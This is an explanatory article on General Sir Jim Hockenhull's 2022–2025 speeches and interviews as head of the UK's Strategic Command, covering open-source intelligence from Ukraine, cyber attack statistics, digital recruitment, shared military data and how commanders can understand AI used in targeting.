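# General Sir Jim Hockenhull's speeches and interviews on defence technology, 2022–2025

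## Hockenhull's post and the record of his public appearances

General Sir Jim Hockenhull is a retired British Army officer who led the UK's joint command for intelligence, cyber operations, special forces and military networks from May 2022 to March 2026. He joined the Intelligence Corps in 1986. According to *Sir Jim Hockenhull*, a profile by the armed forces' broadcaster Forces News, he spent most of his career in joint posts, including ten years on operational tours. From December 2018 to May 2022 he was Chief of Defence Intelligence, the head of the Ministry of Defence's intelligence organisation. In that post he published Russia's plan to invade Ukraine a week before the invasion, a decision he discussed in The Record's 2026 interview *Britain's next war won't be an away game*. He left the Army in June 2026.

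In Forces News' *Top UK general says decision to publish Putin's Ukraine invasion plan*, Hockenhull recalled spending more than thirty years making sure he was never in a building where a journalist might be near. But as commander he gave several speeches and interviews, mostly to defence specialists and arms companies. He talked about intelligence from public sources, cyber operations, the shortage of digital recruits, shared data, AI and, by 2025, a planned network to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces.

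### What the command did

The Ministry of Defence set up Strategic Command in April 2012 as Joint Forces Command and renamed it in December 2019. It ran what the Royal Navy, the Army and the Royal Air Force all need but none of them owns. Hockenhull listed these functions at DSEI, a large arms fair held in London every two years, in *Gen Jim Hockenhull DSEI 2023 Keynote* (2023). They included intelligence, cyber, special forces, logistics, medical services and overseas bases, along with the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which runs British operations overseas, and Defence Digital, which is responsible for the networks. The command also produced military doctrine and ran staff education.

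Hockenhull's post made him a spokesman for defence on data, cyber and AI because he was responsible for the underlying systems. In *Leading the cyber and electromagnetic domain*, he said his people had to protect 230,000 users and half a million devices. He also oversaw the National Cyber Force, the UK's offensive cyber organisation, jointly with the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Strategic Command led for defence on the "cyber and electromagnetic domain", the armed forces' term for computer networks and the radio spectrum as a single area of operations.

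He told Forces News that his function in this job was "not to command anything" but to support and enable other people. He called himself an "Accidental General" and seldom saw a need to wear uniform. Asked about the top post in the armed forces, Chief of the Defence Staff, he said others had been better suited to it.

That is partly modesty, but it also describes a real limit on his power. The programme for the 2023 fair, UK Strategic Command's *Sharpening Defence's Edge*, includes a talk by one of his directors on how to drive integration "in a Delegated Levene model". This refers to the Levene reforms of 2011, which gave the heads of the three services control over much of their own spending. Under that arrangement, a joint commander could design a common data standard but had to persuade the services to buy equipment that met it. In Forces News' *Strategic Command*, he argued for integration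 on the grounds that Britain has a fine navy, army and air force but fights with all of them at once, so somebody has to make them into one force. He told his RUSI audience in February 2024 that this was his most important role.

Taken literally, the line about commanding nothing was too strong. The Permanent Joint Headquarters and the special forces both came under him, and in September 2025 he told an audience that he was proud to command the special forces.

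Hockenhull (2025) announced in *General Sir Jim Hockenhull's DSEI 2025 Keynote Speech* on 9 September 2025 that his organisation had become Cyber and Specialist Operations Command (CSOC) the week before, and introduced himself as its first commander. He had led the renamed command for six months when General Sir Robert Magowan succeeded him in March 2026, which some biographical notes wrongly give as the date of the renaming.

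The new name came with a more conventionally military role. In 2023 Hockenhull had called Strategic Command a "Defence Enterprise organisation". He now described CSOC as a military command alongside the Navy, Army and Air Force. It also took on five jobs from the Strategic Defence Review, the government's review of defence policy and forces published in June 2025:

- a Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, due by November 2025, with a Digital Warfighting Group to follow by July 2026;
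- the Digital Targeting Web, the planned network that would let one unit's sensor direct another unit's weapon;
- better coordination of intelligence across defence, through the Military Intelligence Services;
- a Defence Counter-Intelligence Unit, also due by November 2025;
- stronger medical services.

The new cyber force was to work beside the National Cyber Force, which kept the offensive mission and its joint oversight with GCHQ. Hockenhull did not mention Defence Digital or Defence Support, the logistics organisation, among the parts of the new command. Both had been on his list two years earlier, and he did not explain their absence.

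### The AI policy he inherited

Hockenhull's predecessor as head of Strategic Command, General Sir Patrick Sanders, had already made strong claims about AI. In *UK Strategic Commander DSEI 2021 Speech*, Sanders (2021) told the arms fair that battlefield advantage would come from sensing, understanding and coordinating faster than the enemy, and "will not come from platforms", meaning ships, aircraft and tanks. He called the force this required "software defined, hardware enabled". He quoted the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, ranking AI above fire and electricity, and warned that adversaries would gain "a decisive advantage" unless Britain competed harder in AI.

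Sanders limited the claim to narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task, and he named plausible uses such as cyber defence and intelligence processing. But his evidence did not fully support his conclusion. His most striking figure was that the processor in a self-driving car had 800 times the power of the best one on any military platform, including the F-35 fighter. If that is right, it is a good reason to worry about how slowly armed forces buy computers, but it is little evidence on whether AI decides battles.

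Five months later Russia invaded Ukraine. The policy that Hockenhull inherited, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), appeared on 15 June 2022, about a month after he took over. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, opened it by conceding that the invasion had brought "industrial-age warfare" back to Europe, but he still argued for AI. The ministry wanted to become, for its size, the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation in AI. It planned to make its workforce and data ready for AI, adopt the technology "at pace and scale", strengthen the British companies that supply it, and try to influence how other countries develop it.

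The ministry defined AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that may let machines do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence. It separated "AI Now", the mature data science and machine learning that it could roll out at once, from "AI Next", which meant research. It promised that humans would keep political control of nuclear weapons however AI was used in strategic systems. For other systems, it said the right level of human control would vary with the design, the mission and the setting.

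Its evidence that any of this worked was modest. The British Army first used AI on an operation in May 2021, when soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried a machine-learning planning aid during the NATO exercise Spring Storm. The software processed data on terrain and surroundings. The ministry reported a "significant reduction" in planning time and results at least as good as the human team's, but gave no figures for either finding.

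The ministry said, "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." Its head office set policy, and each service and department was to pursue the kinds of AI that suited it. Strategic Command was responsible for making the results work together across land, sea, air, space and cyber. Two small bodies jointly kept the work coherent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit wrote the policy frameworks, and the Defence AI Centre was the focal point for research and technical questions.

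The centre was partly Strategic Command's own creation. Sanders had announced it in a speech at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. The Stack reported that he presented it as his command's first step in AI and set out principles to go with it. Those principles reappear almost unchanged among the aims of the 2022 strategy. By September 2023 Hockenhull was describing the centre as something "we have established", and its head, Commodore Rachel Singleton, was chairing sessions at DSEI on the command's programme.

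Hockenhull therefore spoke about AI as the officer responsible for connecting systems. He could draw on a technical centre but had no authority over AI policy as a whole. No official, in his office or elsewhere, was answerable for whether British forces adopted AI. In keeping with that position, he presented AI at DSEI in 2023 mainly as a way to raise productivity, "if we get this right", though he also repeated Sanders's argument that the future was "software defined".

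### Where and when he spoke

The government published the full texts of four speeches Hockenhull gave as commander, two for RUSI and two for DSEI. Its website shows the date of publication, which can be later than the date of delivery. *How open-source intelligence has shaped the Russia-Ukraine war* went online on 9 December 2022, but he gave the talk on 7 November, according to RUSI's listing for the recording, *How Open-Source Intelligence Has Shaped the Russia-Ukraine War* (2022). The National (2022) reported on the talk the next day. He delivered his cyber address on 15 February 2024, according to RUSI's *Leading in the Cyber and Electromagnetic Domain* (2024), and the government published the text on 23 February.

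Two other dates have to be inferred. The Record's *UK National Cyber Force operations to become ‘more embedded’ with policing* (2023) says he appeared on stage on a Tuesday at Predict, a conference run by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. Recorded Future (2023) advertised the London event for 14 November, which was a Tuesday. The Forces News interviews can be placed in late January 2024 because one photograph in the profile has a credit dated 25 January, and BFBS Radio's *What is Strategic Command?*, a podcast with the same interviewer, came out on 29 January.

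He also spoke in Washington in April 2024, and Atlantic Council's *General Jim Hockenhull on an innovative UK Strategic Command* (2024) is a video of the conversation. Organisers advertised him as a speaker at two events in early 2025. WBR listed him for DGI, a geospatial intelligence conference in London, and Defence iQ's *General Sir Jim Hockenhull* advertised a keynote at C4ISR Global, an event on command, communications and surveillance systems, with AI and decision-making on the agenda. No report of what he said at either event has come to light, and the advertisements alone cannot support a claim about his views.

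| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2022 | RUSI members' webinar | Full text, published 9 December 2022; press report in The National; recording for members |
| 12 September 2023 | DSEI keynote, London | Full text |
| 14 November 2023 | Predict conference, London | Press report in The Record |
| Late January 2024 | Forces News interviews | Articles with quotations; full-length video |
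| 15 February 2024 | RUSI address, London | Full text, published 23 February 2024; press report; recording for members |
| 18 April 2024 | Atlantic Council, Washington | 59-minute video |
| 10–12 February 2025 | DGI, London | Speaker listing only |
| 30 April 2025 | C4ISR Global | Agenda only |
| 9 September 2025 | DSEI keynote, London | Full text; video for members and attendees |

The official texts are the best evidence of what he argued, but they are not complete transcripts. The text of the 2022 webinar would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read aloud, while RUSI's recording lasts 34 minutes. The rest is presumably introductions and questions, and only RUSI members can hear it. The National quoted him as saying that "every citizen, every phone has become a sensor", but the government's version reads "practically every citizen", so either someone edited the text or he made the point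 twice.

Press paraphrases of Hockenhull's remarks should be treated with caution. The National reported that he argued the side that first got the upper hand in open-source intelligence would "win". In the official text, he says the winner is whoever learns fastest, which is a broader claim about adapting in war and much easier to defend.

The Predict conversation has no official text, but Hockenhull reused his lines, so his other speeches can help check quotations from it. The Record quoted him joking that anyone who squints hard enough can learn any lesson they like from Ukraine. He had made the same joke at DSEI two months earlier and made it again at RUSI the following February, and the government published it both times.

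He also spoke mostly to friendly audiences and interviewers. Forces News serves the armed forces, and the DSEI audience included many companies that sell to them. The Record describes itself as editorially independent, but it belongs to Recorded Future, which ran Predict. His interviewer there, Sir Alex Younger, a former head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, sat on the company's board. Younger did ask him one awkward question, about why a war in a supposedly high-tech age seemed to depend on artillery shells.

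Hockenhull gave the 2026 interview to The Record after he had left the Army, and the outlet edited it for length and clarity. It is his own account of his decisions, and he gave more detail than he had in office. At Predict he had said that only one person agreed with him about publishing the intelligence on Russia's plans, and in the 2026 interview he named that person as Ben Wallace.

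## Lessons from Ukraine: open-source intelligence, cyber operations and recruitment

### Publishing the invasion plan

In a rare public interview in August 2022, Hockenhull told the BBC that he had believed since November 2021 that Russia would invade Ukraine (*Ukraine war*, 2022). He told the Predict audience that about ten days before the war began, Russia put out a story that its troops were leaving the border. He wanted to answer it with Defence Intelligence's own reports, and on 17 February 2022 the organisation tweeted a map of the routes the invasion would take. The Record quoted him recalling that people likened the map to the arrows in *Dad's Army*, a television comedy about elderly wartime volunteers. The BBC and Sky News were drawing the same arrows a week later.

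He reasoned that a false story is almost impossible to dispel once it is out, so the truth has to be published first. He called this "pre-bunking". In the 2026 interview with The Record, he said that he and Wallace had also wanted Moscow to see how much they knew. The release ended by saying that Putin could still choose peace, though Hockenhull thought that extremely unlikely. He decided that a single tweet would not be enough, so a small team began working out which classified material Defence Intelligence could release without exposing its sources, and daily updates followed.

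The disclosure did not stop the invasion, so the case for it depends on how it affected what people believed. Sir Jeremy Fleming, then head of GCHQ, thought such releases had helped counter Moscow's claim that Ukraine was the threat. But he conceded in Forces News' *Ukraine marks 'sea change' in use of secret intelligence* that they had worked better in the West than elsewhere.

Jeffrey Michaels was harsher about the daily updates in RUSI's *Ukraine*, a commentary from the first months of the war. He argued that the updates favoured publicity over analysis. One stated that heavy artillery in crowded cities raises the risk of civilian casualties. Michaels thought independent analysts were doing better with open sources alone. He also pointed out that intelligence agencies had underestimated Ukraine's ability to defend itself, a failure that the praise had obscured.

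Hockenhull conceded part of this in 2026. His analysts knew that Russia planned to take Kyiv in five to seven days and finish most of the operation in about 35, and a week before the invasion they wrote an assessment of Russia's weaknesses. They knew much less about how Ukraine would fight. He attributed this to the Ukrainians' reluctance to share their plans with anyone, while Michaels blamed the agencies' habit of studying enemies and neglecting friends. Both explanations may be true.

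Hockenhull's forecast in the BBC interview was also too cautious in one respect. He said it was unrealistic to expect a decisive shift in the south in the coming months, and that neither side would take decisive action that year. According to a chronology by Euromaidan Press, Ukraine had retaken the Kharkiv region and the western part of Kherson, in the south, by the end of 2022. He was right to expect a long war, and his broader forecast was correct if "decisive" means ending the war.

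### The "first digital war"

Open-source intelligence draws on material that anyone can find or buy, such as satellite images and social media posts. In his November 2022 talk to RUSI, Hockenhull said that the practice was old, citing the Foreign Broadcast Information Service of 1941, but that technology had changed its volume and speed and let far more people take part. He said the conflict in Ukraine could "in some ways" be viewed as the first digital war, because much of the digital capability came from commercial services rather than traditional military systems. Commercial satellites let Ukrainian forces see further, and AI used alongside commercial software helped them act faster.

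He described six effects of open-source intelligence on the war:

- It gave warning. Commercial imagery, technical data and social media showed Russian deployments from the spring of 2021.
- It built public confidence. People in Ukraine and the West could follow events for themselves, which he linked to Western governments' willingness to keep helping.
- It exposed Russian falsehoods. When Russia claimed in mid-February 2022 that its troops were withdrawing, open-source analysts showed that they were moving into better positions to attack.
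- It multiplied the force. Practically every citizen with a phone became a sensor, and commercial networks carried the reports when jamming disrupted military ones.
- It drew on the crowd. Ukrainians reported Russian units through standard chatbots, so analysts could compare many accounts and did not have to judge a single one.
- It thinned the fog of war, for example by helping analysts assess battle damage.

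A year later, at Predict, he gave a good example of the fourth and fifth effects, which overlap. Ukrainians photographed incoming missiles with their phones, and a network used the pictures to estimate each missile's path and warn people further along it. He did not say how much any of the six effects contributed. The second effect's contribution is especially hard to isolate, since Western governments had many other reasons to support Ukraine.

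Hockenhull was frank about the limits of open-source intelligence. He compared his years as an intelligence officer to assembling a jigsaw with too few pieces and no box lid. Open sources, he said, supply an almost infinite number of pieces, and therefore an almost infinite number of possible pictures. He added that they bring more opinions but not much more truth, and that the open-source community sometimes follows a false trail.

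Hockenhull thought open-source intelligence was strong on what is happening, where and when, but weak on why and on what comes next, so he wanted secret sources too for those questions. Before the invasion, for example, commercial images could show troops massing near the border, but the map of where they would go came from classified intelligence. Secret sources can also fail to predict what comes next, as his August forecast showed.

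This division of labour explains why his main proposal was to make more use of open source. He estimated that it contributed "somewhere in the region of 20%" of processes at the time, and said the system used it for "colour and flavour". He wanted to invert the figure, presumably to about 80%, so that analysts would get their basic picture and context from open sources and add secret intelligence to it.

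The ambition is reasonable, but Hockenhull did not say what the 20% measured, so nobody could tell whether defence had reached the target. The figure could be a share of reports, of analysts' time or of the budget, and an agency could raise its share of reports just by citing more newspapers.

### The threat formula

Hockenhull also wanted open sources to help analysts judge context. The usual formula, he said, is that threat equals capability plus intent. He proposed adjusting that sum for the setting:

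- in a largely benign context, threat = (capability + intent) ÷ context;
- in a more contested context, threat = (capability + intent) × context.

In an invented example, a country has a capability of 4 and an intent of 3, and context is set at 2. In a benign setting the threat is 7 ÷ 2, or 3.5. In a contested one it is 7 × 2, or 14, which is four times as high for the same forces and intentions. This makes sense, because a large military exercise is more threatening in a crisis than in a quiet year.

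Because he set no scales, the totals cannot reliably rank countries. A second invented country with a capability of 2 and an intent of 6 would total 8, ahead of the first country's 7. If capability were measured out of 100 instead of 10, the first country's capability score would become 40 and the second's 20. The totals would then be 43 and 26, reversing the order although neither country had changed.

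The formula also assigns a threat score to countries with no hostile intent. An ally with a capability of 4 and an intent of 0 scores 8 in a contested setting, more than twice what the first country scores in a benign one. Multiplying capability by intent would fix this, but planners have some reason to keep counting the forces of friendly countries, because intentions can change much faster than armies. Hockenhull offered the formula as his own view, and it is best read as a reminder to ask about context.

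### Speed and the law

In a passage of the 2022 talk that deserves more scrutiny than it got, Hockenhull said he wanted defence to focus on the consequences of moving too slowly "rather than the challenge over making sure we always comply with legislative policy". He added that "anything that steps in the way of our understanding we need to burn back".

The phrase "legislative policy", which the government kept in the official text, is unclear. If he meant the ministry's own rules on buying and handling data, he had a good point, because delay does harm that is rarely recorded and the ministry can rewrite its rules. His next request, for more financial freedom in dealing with companies, supports this reading. If he meant legislation, the argument fails, because a general can ask ministers to seek a change in the law but cannot sacrifice compliance for speed.

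Hockenhull acknowledged "challenges around the ethical and moral position" of turning citizens into sensors. He answered that Ukrainians were fighting a war of national survival and were committed to playing their part. That is a strong justification for Ukraine, but it does not extend to a British agency collecting social media posts in peacetime, when his reforms would have begun.

### Cyber operations and jamming

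In his February 2024 address at RUSI, Hockenhull rejected the claim that the cyber-attacks expected in Ukraine never came. He said Russia had mounted a sustained cyber-attack in the three months before the invasion, and Ukraine had withstood it through its own preparation and with help from large companies. In December 2023 a massive cyber-attack hit Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile network. Hockenhull thought it was meant more to shock the population than to hinder the war effort.

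But Hockenhull also said that "cyber alone is rarely decisive", and he struggled to think of a cyber-attack that had been. He wanted commanders to combine cyber with other operations, so they had to be sure that a capability would be available at the right place and time. Otherwise they would always add it at the last moment.

His 2026 interview shows why that assurance is hard to give. Cyber operations often depend on a weakness in the target's systems, and a routine software update can remove it. He compared the tools to Lego bricks that skilled people put together for one target at one moment. His solution was for operators to renew their access continually, as part of wider campaigns. That makes a capability more likely to be available when needed, but a commander still could not rely on it the way they could on a stored missile.

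He worried more about electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of radio, radar and navigation signals. Britain had largely moved away from it during twenty years in Iraq and Afghanistan. He cited RUSI research suggesting that the dense electronic environment in Ukraine was preventing 10,000 drones a month from operating effectively, and potentially destroying them.

The figure comes from RUSI's *Meatgrinder*, a 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, and is less precise than Hockenhull made it sound. While discussing Russian jamming, they put total Ukrainian drone losses at about 10,000 a month, but their summary does not attribute every loss to jamming. UAS Vision noted that the estimate came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers. Hockenhull's other figure, roughly one major jamming system for every 10 kilometres of front, matches the report.

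Hockenhull's favourite lesson from the war was that Ukraine excelled at learning and adapting while Russian forces had failed to do so, as he said in a March 2023 speech summarised in UK Defence Journal's *Britain will learn lessons from Ukraine conflict* (2023). However, Watling and Reynolds found in their report that the Russians, though slow to anticipate new threats, could steadily improve how they used key systems.

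When Younger asked him about artillery shells at Predict, Hockenhull accepted that the war looked like a struggle of attrition, but expected adaptive technology, information and smart targeting to "unlock" it. Two years later they had not. Euromaidan Press describes 2025 as a Russian war of attrition for the rest of the Donetsk region. It also lists drones guided by fibre-optic cable among that year's developments. These have no radio link to jam, so they support his view that unprotected drones become worthless and armies must find a way round the problem. But adaptation need not lead to a breakthrough when both sides keep adapting.

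At Predict he also said he expected the National Cyber Force to become "much more embedded" in police, intelligence and military operations. Its work already ranged from organised crime and online child sexual exploitation to counter-terrorism and war. He argued that Britain's adversaries gain an advantage by ignoring the law, and that the force could give Britain an advantage of its own. Police work often ends in court, where defendants can challenge the evidence, a difficulty soldiers and spies seldom face. In The Record's account, he did not say how secret hacking would fit with that.

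### Why the attack counts show no trend

At DSEI in 2023, Hockenhull said there had been "over 6 million attacks on MOD networks" the year before. At the 2025 fair, he said that in two years defence had caught over 90,000 attempts by "Russian speaking actors" to penetrate its systems. That is about 45,000 a year, less than 1% of the earlier figure, so side by side the two figures look like a very large improvement.

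The two numbers can't support a conclusion when compared, because the first covered attacks by anyone and the second only those by Russian speakers. He also didn't define an "attack" or an attempt to penetrate a system. An attack may include an automated probe that never comes close to getting in, while an attempt to penetrate a system sounds narrower.

Officials described the 90,000 attacks inconsistently. A May 2025 story carried by Classic FM reported that the ministry associated them with hostile states and counted twice as many as in the previous two years, partly because the military had become better at spotting them. John Healey, then defence secretary, spoke of "state-linked sources" in The Independent's *New command will counter ‘continual and intensifying’ cyber warfare, says Healey*. The Royal Navy (2025) called them "sub-threshold" attacks, meaning hostile acts short of war,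 but a Russian-speaking hacker may not work for any state.

The period covered by the figure also changed. In February 2025 Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, was already using "more than 90,000" for the previous two years, according to The Independent's *Military to fast-track recruitment of ‘cyber warriors’ as online threat grows*. In September Hockenhull gave the same number for the "last two years", which should have covered different months. In November the UK Ministry of Defence's *First fast-track cyber defenders now protecting UK from daily digital threats* (2025) gave it as an annual total, which would double the rate.

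The blogger Toby Lewis called such attack totals "massively subjective" and found a claim that the Northern Ireland Assembly had suffered a billion attacks in 2022. The counts support Hockenhull's statement that his people faced hostile activity every day, but they cannot show whether that activity was growing.

### The battle for digital recruits

In September 2023 Hockenhull said that defence had to win the battle for digital talent. Five months later he told RUSI that "we are losing that battle". Too few people had the skills, and only some of them wanted to work for the government. His deputy, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, said that defence was running out of skills and people faster than money, a remark repeated in The Record's *UK military to establish new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command*.

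His first remedy was a bursary for sixth-formers, which he announced at DSEI in 2023. It began as a pilot for 100 students in Lancashire, where the National Cyber Force was moving, and he said he had "ambitious plans to scale this effort into the thousands". Blackburn College, one of the colleges taking part, advertised two years of funding, a high-performance laptop and mentoring.

At RUSI he outlined a possible career path for cyber recruits. They would train in cyber first and join a service or the Civil Service afterwards. They would study for a degree while working, and their pay would depend on skill rather than rank. He expected most to leave for jobs in industry by 25, and hoped they would join the reserves and later return at a higher rank. He could also imagine someone from business taking a senior cyber post, though not taking over an armoured brigade.

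The plan's weakness is that defence would pay to train people it expected to lose. Hockenhull presented this as a benefit to the economy, and it may well be one. Whether the plan works for defence depends on how many people return, and he gave no estimate.

The ministry adopted part of the model in 2025 with a fast-track scheme for people who already had technical skills. It cut basic training from ten weeks to about one month and followed it with three months of specialist instruction. Forces News' *The hunt for the next Alan Turing* (2025) reported starting salaries above £40,000 and up to £25,000 more in skills pay. Pay was therefore partly based on skill, but recruits still joined a service at the start and held a fixed rank, corporal in the RAF or leading hand in the Navy. The first intake did not include the Army. Some people asked why defence did not already have these skills, and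 whether it was lowering its standards.

In 2026 Hockenhull recalled a first cohort of about 40, of whom only one dropped out, which would leave about 39 graduates. The published figures are lower. The ministry had planned for about 32 recruits, and described the graduates of November 2025 as both "around 30" and "more than 30" in the same announcement. Forces News' *Vital work unseen, but not unfelt* put the number at 26, all men. Hockenhull may have included other trainees or misremembered.

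The Royal Navy's own figures support the low dropout rate, since all 14 of its recruits passed basic training. But a low rate is easier to achieve over four months with a small, carefully chosen group. Graduates must serve at least three years after training, so the scheme's effect on retention will not be clear before late 2028.

The bursaries grew more slowly than Hockenhull had hoped. The first 100 students finished in April 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First Digital and STEM Bursary students graduate*. In January 2026 the ministry's *500 students now learning latest digital and cyber defence skills* announced a larger scheme, but its title overstated the number of current students. Pollard (2026), in *Armed Forces*, told Parliament that the 500 were three intakes of 100, 115 and 285, and that the first had already graduated. That left 400 studying, all in Lancashire.

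The ministry also reported that 25% of participants had applied for defence programmes in science and technology, but did not say how many had been accepted. More than two years after the announcement, Hockenhull had a working local scheme but not the thousands of recruits he had promised.

### How others reported the speeches

*Gaining upper hand in social media war is 'key to Ukraine victory'*, Harding's report of the 2022 talk for The National, opens with the power of social media and of citizens acting as spotters. It drops "in some ways" from the line about the first digital war and omits the threat formula, the 20% estimate, the remark about legislative policy and the point that open sources are weak at explaining why things happen and what will happen next. But it includes a caution missing from the official text, against "looking in those locations where the light illuminates most".

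*Open-Source Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, a January 2023 paper by Tamir Hayman for the Israeli think tank INSS, also began with the first digital war and drew lessons for Israel. It too omitted the formula, the 20% and the legal remark, but it discussed the threat to users' privacy more directly than Hockenhull had. Hockenhull's central proposal was that open sources should become the base, whereas Hayman wrote that they could serve only as a "supplementary layer" for classified ones.

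The Record's 2024 report *Now the 'most dangerous time I can remember'* led with that warning from Hockenhull and fairly included his next sentence, that war was neither inevitable nor imminent. It linked the drone figure to a RUSI study of jammed American guided bombs. It quoted his admission about losing the battle for talent and his idea of recruiting people from business at senior level. It left out the sponsorship of sixth-formers, the degrees and the skill-based pay, so readers learned much more about the shortage than about his plan to fix it.

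## Shared data and AI in military decisions

Hockenhull made his fullest case for shared data in his keynote at DSEI on 12 September 2023. He rejected the view that Britain had a "hollow force" or too little money. He said defence would have a budget of over £50 billion the following year and needed to become much more effective and efficient. He set out how under the headings of people, partnerships and productivity, and said greater integration would help with all three.

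In the section on people, he announced the digital bursary and asked defence to treat regulars, reservists, civil servants, contractors, industry and academics as one workforce. In the section on partnerships, he said that allies had to build working relationships before a war because "you can't surge trust", and that operating the same equipment would make it easier to train together and supply each other. He wanted allies to cooperate in this way, and to be able to share data, on small and medium projects as well as on very large ones such as the Global Combat Air Programme, a British, Japanese and Italian project to develop a fighter jet. The section on productivity was mostly about data.

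### From common standards to faster decisions

Hockenhull claimed that more accurate data would speed up decisions on and off the battlefield. He did not work through an example. In a hypothetical one, a Royal Navy radar detects a missile heading for an Army base.

1. **Common standards.** The two services have already agreed which details the radar must pass on, in what format, and how their computers will exchange them.
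2. **Common access.** The Army's air defence unit can use the radar track at once, without asking the Navy or the radar's manufacturer to release it.
3. **Simulation.** Software tries out possible responses thousands of times on what he called "data twins", presumably digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems that live data keeps current.
4. **Decision.** The commander chooses sooner because nobody has had to find, convert and recheck the data, and an Army weapon can fire on a Navy sensor's information.

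He expected the same approach to keep more equipment available, and he admitted that common access would need significant policy changes. The aim was "evidence-based decisions, rather than generating decision-based evidence".

The case for the first two steps is strong, since time that staff spend converting data is wasted. The case for the third is weaker, because a battle simulation needs a model of how the enemy will behave, and if that model is wrong, a million runs will all repeat the mistake. In 2022 Hockenhull's analysts knew Russia's plan but much less about how Ukraine would fight, and more simulations could not have supplied the missing information. Simulation is more reliable for spare parts, where past demand is a decent guide to future demand.

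Hunter and Bowen took this objection further in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, arguing that command depends on abduction (finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence), while machine learning depends on induction (generalising from examples). More data and computing power would therefore not make AI very useful in command. They were writing in 2023 about narrow AI, and their argument applies less well to the general-purpose models that came later. It also barely weakens the case for simpler uses, such as recognising vehicles in photographs.

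### The Integration Design Authority and the suppliers

A new team in Strategic Command, the Integration Design Authority, was to lead the first step. Hockenhull said it would draw up a blueprint for common systems, decide what information they had to exchange and set the standards and protocols. UK Strategic Command's *The launch of the Integration Design Authority* (2023) described its role more modestly, as "advising and assuring project level requirements". On that description, the team could tell a project that its new radio would not connect to anyone else's but could not stop the purchase.

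RUSI's *UK Strategic Command's Strategy* (2021) had already argued that the command lacked the authority to deliver the integration it promised. Money made this worse, because a service might have to pay for a connection that mainly helped another service. Major General Robin Anderton-Brown, the director responsible for the new team, recognised the problem and wanted to judge value by what the whole of defence could do rather than "through a narrow financial lens". In the same month, officials and companies met at a RUSI workshop to look for quick results that could build support for the effort, and for lessons from outside defence, including from finance. Kaushal's *First Steps Towards Realising Integration as a Service* describes the workshop.

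Hockenhull told the arms companies in his audience that he needed them "to meet us halfway". He said three things would undermine integration: restrictive practices, a lack of assured support during a conflict, and vendor lock-in, which makes it very expensive for a customer to change supplier. He asked companies to help develop the technical standards, to work together across land, sea, air, space and cyber, and to consider how products they already sold to one part of defence could serve the rest. He also asked them "to not lock down our data or indeed yours".

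The ministry has a strong claim to its own data. The last three words of the request are much more ambitious, because a company's data may give it an edge over its rivals, and Hockenhull offered no payment or terms for sharing it. He also could not rely on standard contracts for AI. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the ministry's usual terms on intellectual property grew up around patents, designs and technical documents. They were not written for training data or model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

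The requests were still outstanding nearly three years later. The Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter from its leaders to all staff in June, promised to look for a way of buying AI that avoids vendor lock-in and to speed up work on a shared "data mesh".

The keynote seems to have attracted little press attention. GovConExec's *UK Forms Defense Organization Focused on Integration* reported the launch of the new authority but wrongly named Hockenhull's deputy, Copinger-Symes, as head of Strategic Command. UK Strategic Command's own account, *Sharpening Defence's Edge at DSEI 2023* (2023), focused on partnerships, recruitment and lessons from Ukraine, and mentioned AI only as a topic of talks and panels.

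### What Hockenhull said about AI

Hockenhull devoted three sentences of the keynote to AI, about 80 words out of more than 2,000. He called it a fundamental change to many aspects of life that offered defence "significant opportunity" and "not a little challenge too". He then said the Defence AI Centre would help deliver the 2022 strategy, and that AI could raise productivity by moving staff "up the value chain", presumably by giving routine work to machines and harder work to people. He did not say what the challenge was or connect AI with weapons or targets.

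He was more forthcoming a few months later, in Forces News' *UK must 'exploit' AI opportunities whilst remaining morally sound*. He said that AI was helping analysts identify targets with "pace and accuracy". This is a claim about current use, but the article gives no figures and names no system. He also described the risks that adversaries could use AI against British capabilities and that British forces could fail to understand their own AI.

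His argument about the second risk can be laid out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some military decisions kill people.
2. Anyone who makes such a decision needs "surety" that they are making it accurately and properly.
3. Surety about a decision that relies on AI requires understanding how the AI is working and what it is doing.
4. So forces that bring AI into lethal decisions must understand it.

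The first premise is a fact. The second is reasonable if "surety" means well-founded confidence, since commanders have never had certainty. The third is the difficult one, because "understanding" an AI system can mean knowing its inner workings or knowing how reliable it is and where it fails.

### Testing the third premise

Take an invented model that searches drone footage for rocket launchers. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles.

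If understanding means knowing the inner workings, an officer must be able to say why the model flagged a particular vehicle. That is often impossible with a large neural network, so the rule would keep the model out of targeting however well it performed. The rule would allow a simple program that flagged every vehicle above a certain length, even if that program made far more mistakes, which is odd because the argument began with the need for accuracy.

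If understanding means knowing tested reliability and limits, the officer may use the model in conditions like those of its tests. This is a more demanding standard than it sounds:

| | Test footage | Real district |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 100 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 900 | 9,990 |
| Correct alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 9 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 91% | 8% |

The model's error rates are the same in both columns, but launchers are much rarer in the real district, so most of the alerts there are false. An officer who knew only the test result would trust the alerts far too much, and seeing a diagram of the network would not correct that mistake.

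But a model's inner workings still matter. If every launcher in the test footage stood beside trees, the model may have learned to recognise trees, and engineers who examined it might discover this before an enemy did. The enemy will be looking for such flaws, which links the two risks Hockenhull treated separately. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone is not enough to assure AI in systems that pose serious risks. The third premise is most convincing if it requires both tested reliability in the conditions of use and enough knowledge of the inner workings to find failures that the tests would miss.

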